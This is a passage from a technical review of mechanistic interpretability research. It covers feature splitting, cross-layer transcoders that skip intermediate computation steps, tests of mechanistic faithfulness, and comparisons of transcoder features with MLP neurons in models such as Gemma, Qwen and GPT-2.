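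Some of a feature graph's tail comes from the dictionary. Large dictionaries tend to divide one concept among several narrow features, which researchers call *feature splitting*. This is why no single feature was active on all twelve of the "during" prompts. A related problem is *feature absorption*, where a narrow feature covers some of a broader feature's cases and the broader feature no longer activates on them. An example is a feature that activates on U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

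Feature splitting lengthens the tail in two ways. Across many prompts, a circuit needs several narrow features where one broad feature would have been enough. On a single prompt, several narrow features may be active together. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in the "DAG" prompt, for different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the graph uses three nodes to represent one fact.

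A bigger dictionary makes feature splitting worse. Ameisen and colleagues found that the features promoting "during" became less general as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew. Larger CLTs also have lower reconstruction error, so adding features moves some of the computation out of the error nodes but spreads it over more feature nodes.

To remedy this, they group features by hand into *supernodes*. The features in a supernode play the same role on the given prompt, such as promoting words that start with "D". They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar output vectors or similar connections, but no method covered every kind of group they needed. Their published diagrams show supernodes, so a graph of hundreds of nodes can appear as about ten boxes.

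The number of boxes is a poor measure of how many parts the behaviour needs. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. The features in a group can also be only loosely related. In a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the group for him includes features for other celebrities and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him.

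When a dictionary splits one concept into several features, it is reasonable to count them as one unit. But researchers can group neurons too. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 neurons into six groups for the Dallas question. If we compared grouped features with single neurons, we would attribute to features a reduction that comes from the grouping.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT of about 2.5 million features. They report that the graph for a short factual prompt routinely has 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced person takes about two hours to read one. To group features automatically, their method runs each one on four or five new prompts with related content and compares where the features respond most strongly. One feature seemed to detect the word "is" on the original prompt.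 On the new prompts it responded to various small words just before "capital", so the method labelled it as promoting "capital".

An initial cut by influence left 1,182 features in the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Birardi and Paulo compared their groups of features with a hand-made set from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Features outside the groups don't count towards either score.

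| Grouping | Features | Supernodes | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The hand-made version is easy to read, but only 30% of the influence on the output runs from the prompt through its features. The automatic method raises that share to 53% with 22 times as many features. The number of supernodes rises only from five to eight, so most of the growth is in the number of features per supernode. But the automatic method selects features by meaning instead of influence, and selecting them by influence might reach the same scores with fewer features.

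In a second experiment, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer to "Austin" on prompts about cities in the 49 other states. They suppressed features for the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups for the Dallas prompt and for 38 with the hand-made ones. Changing the answer therefore takes far fewer features than explaining it, just as Marks and colleagues could break verb agreement by removing only a few features. Random features worked for none, and features chosen only for their high influence worked for at most six. Many of the most influential nodes evidently help produce an answer without determining which city it is.

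### How the graphs do on other prompts and models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the 30-million-feature CLT for their case studies of Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and write that even in those cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate shows how selective the published examples are, though it is subjective. A graph can also fail to give insight for reasons unrelated to its tail, such as when the interesting step happens in the attention patterns or when error nodes dominate the prompt.

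In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that already represents "accountant" should continue with "an" instead of "a". The largest model usually gets this right, and its graphs contain features for "accountant" that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, even though little of the graphs' influence flows through them.

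Hanna and Ameisen explain that much of the influence probably flows through nodes that promote articles in general, both "a" and "an". The agreement experiments measured the difference between two verb forms, which cancels out anything that promotes both equally, whereas influence on a single output token includes it. Part of the tail in an attribution graph may therefore consist of parts that the earlier experiments did not count. The library by Hanna and colleagues can also trace the difference between two tokens, which would make the graphs easier to compare with the agreement circuits.

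Other groups have since trained CLTs for open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports scores for GPT-2 and Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports scores for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts.

| CLT | Error or variance missed | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model, one prompt | 11.5% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
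| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 27% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Draye and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 20–30% | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The CLT with the smallest error has the lowest scores. Differences between the prompts may partly explain this. Ameisen and colleagues drew their evaluation prompts from text that is moderately hard for the model, while Draye and colleagues show a graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'. A CLT with a high score may still miss much of the model's activity, and the scores are safest for comparing dictionaries on the same model and prompts.

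Zhuo and colleagues found that a CLT with the same number of features at every layer left over 40% of the variance unexplained in some middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, but under 4% in the last layer. They compared it with a CLT that distributed the same total, 360 active features per token, over the layers itself, and this CLT moved features from the last layers to the middle ones. Overall unexplained variance fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%, and completeness rose from 0.894 to 0.902, but the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617. Small gains at each step add up along a path, so the distribution of features over the layers can matter as much to a full trace as their number.

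Long inputs are harder because the number of active features grows with every token. Der and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over each turn of a conversation, so that every turn has a fixed number of features regardless of its length. They estimated that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens would have about 5,000 nodes over four layers instead of 128,000. Their graph for a real 14-turn conversation had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning at the usual thresholds of 80% and 98% left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, from which they selected by hand the chain of features to describe.

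## When cross-layer transcoders leave out intermediate steps

On the "telephone" prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) higher replacement score came almost entirely from shorter paths. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs also generally beat per-layer transcoders on this score in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with about the same number of parameters. But they say it is an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model. The shorter path is a real simplification if one CLT feature replaces a chain of nearly identical features, but if it skips a step that the model performs, the graph is smaller because it describes a different computation.

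Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how far a replacement model works by the same mechanisms as the original. The faithfulness score in earlier sections instead measures how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves. A replacement model can produce the right output by different steps from the original, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps.

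### A two-step circuit rewritten as a lookup table

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested CLTs on a tiny network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The network has two MLP layers and a residual stream. The first layer has four neurons:

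e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1. If a is −1 and b is 1, f is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. Every input, intermediate value and result has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

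Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Together, the eight features form a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. Four of them correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four each detect a pair whose members are equal and cancel incorrect contributions.

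One step is enough because a single ReLU can detect a whole combination of inputs. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when the inputs are 1, −1, 1, −1, and 0 for the other fifteen combinations. Four units like this, one for each true combination, add up to the right answer.

When the expression is true, the network has three active neurons, two in the first layer and one in the second. The CLT has only one active feature, so its circuit has a third as many nodes. It has no reconstruction error, but it omits the link between the two layers, and cutting that link destroys the network's answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data also had no reconstruction error, and they kept both steps. Their second-layer features take input only from e, f, g and h.

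Ameisen and colleagues hoped that requiring a CLT to match the MLP output at every layer, instead of only the final output, would keep it close to the model's own mechanisms. The toy CLT matches every layer's MLP output exactly but still leaves out an intermediate step.

### Why training favours shortcuts

The reason is the tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a) term of the sparsity penalty, where ‖W‖ is the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. Combined length grows slowly with the number of layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while the lengths for four separate features that each write one such vector add up to 4.

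The tanh further reduces the added penalty for writing to extra layers. Suppose c · ‖W‖ · a is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, which gives a penalty of tanh(2), or 0.96. Writing equally strongly to three more layers doubles the tanh's input to 4, but the penalty rises only to 0.999. A second active feature of the same strength would have doubled the penalty. In CLTs that keep only the k most active features, there is no penalty for writing to more layers.

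Imitating a deep computation in one step usually takes many more units, which works against leaving out intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues accept this in principle. However, the penalty applies only to active features, so a lookup table with many entries incurs little penalty as long as few of them are active at once. The dictionary's size still limits such tables. It can easily hold a table for 16 inputs but surely not one for everything a language model computes, so a real CLT can skip steps this way only for some computations.

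Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, so that writing to four layers would count as 4 instead of 2. A reader of an early version of their work had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. That may be because the tanh still flattens the penalty, whichever way the length is measured. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest jumps. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would also cut the number of layer-to-layer decoders from about 3,200 to about 400.

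### Amplification and intermediate results

Some merging is harmless, as on the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt, where the seven Copenhagen steps that the CLT merged all carried much the same information. A reader of the shorter graph therefore misses little about how the model reaches its answer.

The per-layer graph for that prompt also has a different kind of chain, in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over the following layers. The CLT graph leaves out this exchange, and with it part of how the answer forms, because "Denmark" is a new result and the one the prompt asks for. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, their CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

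Lange and colleagues propose telling the two cases apart by comparing the directions in which the layers write. If a later layer writes in the same direction as an earlier one, it is amplifying the same feature. If the two directions are largely at right angles, the earlier layer has computed a separate intermediate result, and merging it with the later layer's output hides a step. They also recommend cutting the interaction between the layers. The behaviour should survive the cut if both layers contribute independently to one feature, and fail if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result.

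The second test can give the wrong answer for a relay, in which each Copenhagen feature activates the next, because cutting a relay weakens the signal even though every step carries the same information. Comparing directions is more reliable in that case.

### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active at each layer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained all the per-layer transcoders together on a summed loss. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number in the per-layer transcoders was about the same across layers.

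In Gemma-2-2B, they used existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, handwritten prompts and sentences from the internet. They measured how much of the positive contribution in each graph came from features up to a given layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the positive contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

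Shortcuts would produce both patterns, but so would harmless merging, because it also moves features from later layers to the first ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in two public CLTs, the features that write mostly to later layers also tend not to resemble any single neuron in their own layer. This makes them harder to check against the model.

Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and it predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, one important group of late features promotes forms of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. This suggests that the model combines general grammar with a memorised correction. The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell", but it connects mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that respond to particular tokens or are active almost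 everywhere. Someone reading that graph would conclude that the model looks up the whole phrase from memory.

Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb-list features, so they checked whether these features do anything outside the licence. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same steering shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

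Another reader objected that this shows only that one CLT missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic, and that they were working on more cases. The steering results are good evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but one example can't show how often CLTs leave out steps. Lange and colleagues also concede that the CLT's account of the licence could be correct, and that the per-layer transcoders may have added structure the model doesn't use.

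Cross-layer transcoders don't always leave out the intermediate step, as the Dallas example in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. In Gemma-2-2B, Lindsey and colleagues found some paths from Dallas to Austin that passed through Texas features and others that went directly. A direct path may be a shortcut that the model itself takes or one that the transcoder introduced, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell which.

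### If the answers agree, does the route matter?

One commenter on the XOR experiment cared about mechanistic unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The hand calculation below shows what can happen with other values. Its last column gives the sum of four one-step units like ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). This sum is a simplified version of the lookup table, not the output of the trained CLT.

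| a, b, c, d | Active neurons in the network | Network's answer | One-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | e, g and i | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | e | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | e and i | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the larger value of a raises e to 2, which is enough to activate i even though c and d are equal. The one-step version gives 0 because each of its units activates only when both pairs differ. The two versions give the same output on all 16 training inputs but differ outside them.

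Lange and colleagues welcomed the suggestion but held to a stricter standard, since two different methods can agree on every input. For example, repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school give the same product. The right standard depends on the purpose. A shortcut that always agrees with the model is good enough for predicting what the model will do, but not for finding out how many parts it uses, because a one-part circuit with perfect predictions could stand in for a three-part mechanism.

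### Shortcuts within a single layer

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, but they can replace the computation inside one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learns almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature of the form p · ReLU(λ p·x − b), which detects p and outputs all of it at once. The features for the three separate inputs shifted so that they were no longer active on p. One feature had therefore replaced three true units, as in the XOR network. The original layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised p on its own. Such features appeared when repetition and sparsity pressure were together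 strong enough.

A small change in the input shows the difference. If the first entry of p rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the original layer rises, whereas the memorised feature, with λ = 1 and b = 2, raises all three outputs by 0.1. This difference appears in the *Jacobian*, a matrix of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. When Olah added a penalty on the gap between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, the memorised feature disappeared, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. A perfect match may not be the right goal in a real model, because Olah expects superposition to add small responses to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out.

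In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians in the 18-layer model and found that real transcoders appeared to match the original layer less closely as they grew. Larger dictionaries had lowered reconstruction error and raised the graph scores, so neither improvement guarantees a more accurate account of the mechanism.

### Changing the model and its replacement together

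Ameisen and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness more broadly by making the same change to the 18-layer model and to its local replacement, and comparing their responses at each later layer. They changed one token position at a time, either by altering an earlier feature or by adding a feature's input vector or a random vector to the residual stream. They froze the attention patterns in both models.

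One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36, as a fraction of one response's squared size, and the measured error was about 0.4. The gap grew with each layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes came to differ enormously, and more so with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the original model rescales the stream as it changes, while the local replacement keeps the scaling factors fixed.

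Skipped steps would also cause such gaps. In the XOR network, changing e after the first layer alters i, but the CLT has no second-layer feature that could respond. Yet per-layer transcoders, which can't skip layers, scored about the same as CLTs on cosine similarity. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but with the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster. Cross-layer shortcuts therefore probably don't cause most of the disagreement in this model.

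Researchers usually check an attribution graph by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts, but this can easily miss a skipped step. For example, a CLT might have a one-step feature for the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1 that writes to e, g and i. Suppressing it removes i directly in the CLT. In the network, suppressing it removes e and g, so the second-layer neuron loses its input and i falls to 0 as well. The graph's prediction is correct even though the graph wrongly leaves out the second-layer step. When Ameisen and colleagues intervene on features, they also hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values over a range of layers to avoid counting a feature's effect twice, so their interventions can't reveal whether one layer in that range drives the next. To find a missing step, researchers have to change the intermediate result itself, as Lange and colleagues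 did when they steered the verb-list features.

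## Transcoder features compared with the neurons of the same layer

A per-layer transcoder approximates the output of an MLP layer. Its features and the layer's neurons have to account for the same output, so comparing them is the most direct test of whether a circuit needs fewer features than neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 for one layer of GPT-2 small, on a task about dates.

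### Which years come after 1737?

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a number greater than 37. Dunefsky and colleagues used all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and scored the model by

Σ_{y′ > y} p(y′) − Σ_{y′ ≤ y} p(y′)

where y is the last two digits of the first year and p is the model's probability distribution over the two-digit tokens alone. They studied the second-to-last MLP layer, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found to be important for this task. They ranked its neurons and the transcoder's features by how much their activations varied over the prompts, kept the top k, and set the others to zero.

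For k below 24, the features scored higher than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and reaching the same level took many more neurons. At k = 24 the transcoder's score dropped sharply because the feature added there hurts performance. Dunefsky and colleagues also plotted the curve without that feature, but the transcoder still fell short of the original model. As in the worked example in the first section, features do better when few parts are kept, but adding enough neurons can recover the full performance, since all 3,072 of them together are the original layer.

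Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that the 24th feature does harm because it raises the logits of all the two-digit tokens about equally. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score depends only on the relative probabilities of those tokens, and raising all their logits by the same amount leaves these probabilities unchanged. The harm must come from differences in how much the feature raises each logit or from its effect on the last layer.

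Variance is also a poor way to rank units, since here it put a harmful feature ahead of useful ones. A better ranking might have improved the results for either the features or the neurons. The choice of units could also change the score only slightly, because the rest of the model stayed intact. The plotted scores run only from about 0.65 to 0.85, including the score for the model with this layer removed.

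In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that transcoder features and neurons scored in a similar range on a standard set of interpretability tests. But in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a transcoder reconstructed the layer's output better, accounting for 64% of its variance, compared with 16% for the ten most active neurons at each token.

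### Pruning a layer down to its strongest neurons

Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons much more thoroughly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They first converted the neurons into units that, like transcoder features, each have one input direction and one output direction.

A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector and an up vector. Let g and p be their respective dot products with the layer's input. When g is large, the neuron's activation is close to g · p. For example, if g is 3, the activation is about 9 when p is 3 and about −9 when p is −3. These different inputs make the neuron push the residual stream in opposite directions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

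An identity shows what each unit responds to:

g · p = ¼(g + p)² − ¼(g − p)²

When g is positive, as it is for most strong activations, a large positive product requires a large g + p, and a large negative product requires a large g − p. So the positive unit detects the sum of the gate and up vectors, and the negative unit their difference. This holds only for strong activations, which is one reason for the next step.

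At each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the k units with the strongest activations and set the others to zero. They mostly use k = 32, 64 or 128. In Gemma 3 4B, each layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after the split. With k = 64, the pruned layer works like a narrow transcoder with an L0 of 64.

### Matching the output or matching the prediction

An approximation of a layer can be good in two different ways. *Reconstruction* is about the layer's output vector, and the usual measure is the fraction of its variance that the approximation misses. *Replacement* is about what the whole model predicts when approximations stand in for its MLP layers. The measure here is the KL divergence between the original next-token distribution P and the new one P̂:

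KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P̂(w))

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

The share of a layer's variance that an approximation captures can be a poor guide to how well it preserves the model's predictions. For example, a layer's output might have a variance of 99 along a direction that later layers ignore and a variance of 1 along a direction that determines the next word. An approximation that captures only the first direction misses 1% of the variance but ruins the prediction, while one that captures only the second leaves the prediction intact despite missing 99%.

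Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders in both respects, and Shabalin and Piotrowski initially found the same. In Gemma 3 4B, the neurons kept after pruning left more than 100% of the variance unexplained, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. The likely cause is a normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer, which rescales the output of the remaining neurons.

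Shabalin and Piotrowski then fitted one linear map per layer, ŷ = Wy + b, where y is the pruned layer's output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders in Gemma 3 4B and other models, but still explained less of the variance. Adding a second linear map from the layer's input explained more of the variance but did not lower the KL divergence. They conclude that part of what transcoders capture makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

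The comparison isn't quite even. The linear maps were trained partly to reduce the KL divergence itself, and no matching adjustment is described for the transcoders, most of which came ready-made from public collections. Tuning the transcoders the same way might have closed the gap. Even so, the result is informative about the neurons. The map adds no nodes to a circuit, because it only changes the direction in which each neuron writes. It can make up for the thousands of missing neurons only to the extent that their combined contribution is predictable from the strongest few dozen. Much of what a layer's weaker neurons contribute may therefore be redundant or irrelevant to the prediction.

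Neurons compare less favourably with transcoders in attribution graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski used RelP to build graphs from pruned neurons and compared their replacement scores, which they class as a measure of reconstruction, with those of transcoders on 30 prompts. At an L0 of 10 to 100, transcoders from Gemma Scope scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features at each token, did not. At this level of sparsity, less of the trace goes to error nodes with the best features than with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that transcoder circuits may be more compact because a feature can merge several neuron nodes into one.

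However, a transcoder with a high replacement score can still give poor predictions. The smaller Gemma Scope transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had one of the best replacement scores at low L0, but in a test on layer 22 its KL divergence was 4.59, compared with 0.77 for one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders. Whether features or neurons give the better sparse account of a layer depends on the transcoder and on which of these scores one uses.

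### Features that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neuron graphs with transcoder graphs and noticed that many transcoder nodes closely resembled individual neurons. The matching nodes had similar connections, responded most strongly to similar text and promoted similar words. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output weight vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Chance would not produce matches this close, since in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions the best of 20,480 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

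Similar input weights also predict similar behaviour, at least when the similarity is above 0.7. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its matched feature is active, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The median AUC was about 0.98 for pairs with an input similarity of 0.7 to 0.85, but only about 0.66 for the 15 pairs between 0.5 and 0.7. Counts that use the 0.6 threshold therefore probably include some poor matches.

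Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 9% of the features in the dictionary but 64% of the feature activations. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons, because they counted every feature equally, however often it was active. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, and averaged over the second half of each model, neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activations across 13 public transcoders, and for more than half in seven of them. The models are all dense and have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

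For circuits, the share of graph nodes that are neuron features matters more. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced up to 200 short prompts per model and kept either the 100 or the 10 most influential features per token. The table gives the neuron features' percentage of those nodes, using the 0.6 threshold.

| Model | Early third, 100 per token | Early third, 10 per token | Late third, 100 per token | Late third, 10 per token |
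|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 23 | 13 | 46 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25 | 13 | 60 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 11 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 13 | 39 | 38 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 29 | 14 | 59 | 47 |

In late layers, usually about half the nodes or more are near copies of single neurons. Replacing a neuron with its copy doesn't reduce the number of nodes, which limits how much switching from neurons to features can shrink that part of a circuit. Suppose a graph has 100 late-layer features, of which 60 copy one neuron each and 40 stand for five neurons each. The equivalent neuron circuit has 260 nodes, so the features shrink it by a factor of 2.6 overall, compared with a factor of five for the 40 features alone.

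Features could save more nodes in early layers, where few of them match a neuron. In most of these models, the most influential early features are the least likely to be copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as consistent with earlier evidence that early layers rely more on superposition. This pattern may also help explain why neurons and features gave similar results in the agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, if the strongest nodes there were mostly ones that both bases share.

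### Do the other features describe the layer?

A transcoder feature that doesn't match a neuron could be a real unit of computation that the layer spreads over many neurons, which is what transcoders are meant to find. It could also be a pattern that helps reconstruct the layer's outputs but has little to do with how the layer works. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran three tests to distinguish these possibilities, mainly on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

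They began with the test from the previous section, comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum, over all active features, of the product of each feature's output and input vectors, so they could compute it separately for any group of features. The whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and all the other features together reached about 0.05.

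By this measure, the other features add almost nothing. But a similarity of 0.3 is low for the transcoder as a whole, since it corresponds to only 9% of the squared size of the layer's Jacobian. In late layers of the larger Gemma models, neurons pruned without any fitting scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. The test also covers only small changes to the input, and the layer's Jacobian is a sum of single-neuron terms. If Olah is right that a good explanation shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly, a feature that correctly merges many neurons could still score badly.

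The next test compared two training runs of the same transcoder with different random seeds. A feature recurs if the other run contains a feature whose input and output vectors both have a similarity above 0.7 with its own. These are the results for TopK transcoders with an L0 of 64.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Features that are both | Activations from recurring features |
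|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 14% |

Only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million recur, close to the layer's 20,480 units. The numbers are close partly by coincidence, because fewer than half of those 22,000 are neuron features. The last column is more troubling for circuit analysis, because 86% of activations in the largest dictionary come from features that a second training run wouldn't find. If someone retrained the transcoder, a circuit drawn from it would have largely different nodes.

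Not all transcoders are this unstable. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained some with JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned activation threshold and which Ameisen and colleagues used for their dictionaries. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without resembling any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are the best candidates for real structure that isn't visible in the neuron basis. They are also evidence against the claim in the paper's abstract that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer.

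The last test compared each feature's input vector with its random starting value. In a TopK transcoder, the features that matched a neuron ended up almost unrelated to their starting values, with a median similarity near 0. The other features had a median similarity of 0.48, so training had left many of them partly random. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that were ever active had moved far from their starting values, whether or not they matched a neuron.

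This test overlaps with the one on seeds. If two runs learn the same direction but each feature keeps a similarity of c with its own random start, the two features have a similarity of about 1 − c². That is below 0.7 when c is above 0.55. Many of the TopK features have a c above 0.55, so they would fail to recur even if both runs had learned the same direction. Part of the instability may therefore come from incomplete training.

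Starting the input vectors at neuron directions instead of random ones changed the features a lot but the fit only slightly. The share of features whose input vector had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. In transcoders with an L0 of 32, the missed variance rose from 19.5% to 20.9%, and the KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16. Very different dictionaries can apparently describe the same layer about equally well, so the nodes in a feature circuit depend partly on where the input vectors start.

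Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a case where the right units were known. They trained new gated MLPs to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B and checked how many of its 10,240 neurons reappeared. A copy of the same width captured 97.7% of the variance but reproduced 73% of the neurons. A copy with 1,280 neurons captured 85% of the variance but reproduced under 1% of them. The toy lookup tables in the previous section likewise gave nearly the right outputs with almost none of the original parts.

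### Phrases and colours

Transcoders represent some concepts that have no neuron of their own. The clearest examples are two-word phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron in the first six layers that best distinguished the phrase from text with only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the text for the Gemma Scope feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the text for the neuron never did.

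Groups of neurons hold the same information as single features. In the first layer, the best single neuron detected a phrase with an average AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.988 for the best single feature, but eight neurons together reached 0.991. The theory of superposition predicts this kind of compression, in which one feature captures information spread across several neurons. It occurs in the early layers, where neuron features are rare.

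The size of the advantage depends on the transcoder and the model. In Qwen 3 4B, the best-matching features contained the phrase in 21.7% of cases for one transcoder and 2.6% for another, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Neurons also do better when there are more of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few at each token. Its roughly 90,000 expert neurons per layer matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. Transcoders may also do unusually well on phrases. On 113 other classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and programming languages, the best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B clearly beat the best single feature on 70 and lost on 18.

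A second example concerns the word "red". Asked to translate the Russian word for it, Gemma 3 4B activates three relevant neurons in layer 22. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them means "red" by itself. In one TopK transcoder, the graph instead has features whose strongest examples all contain the word "red". The output vector of one of these is roughly

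0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + two smaller terms

and has a similarity of 0.85 with this mixture, against 0.73 with the first neuron alone.

In this example, the transcoder features are easier to understand than the neurons, but there are no fewer of them. The TopK graph has three "red" features where the neuron graph has three neurons. In the Gemma Scope graph for the same prompt, the only related features are neuron features for those same three neurons, and one of these features still mixes "red" with "transparent".

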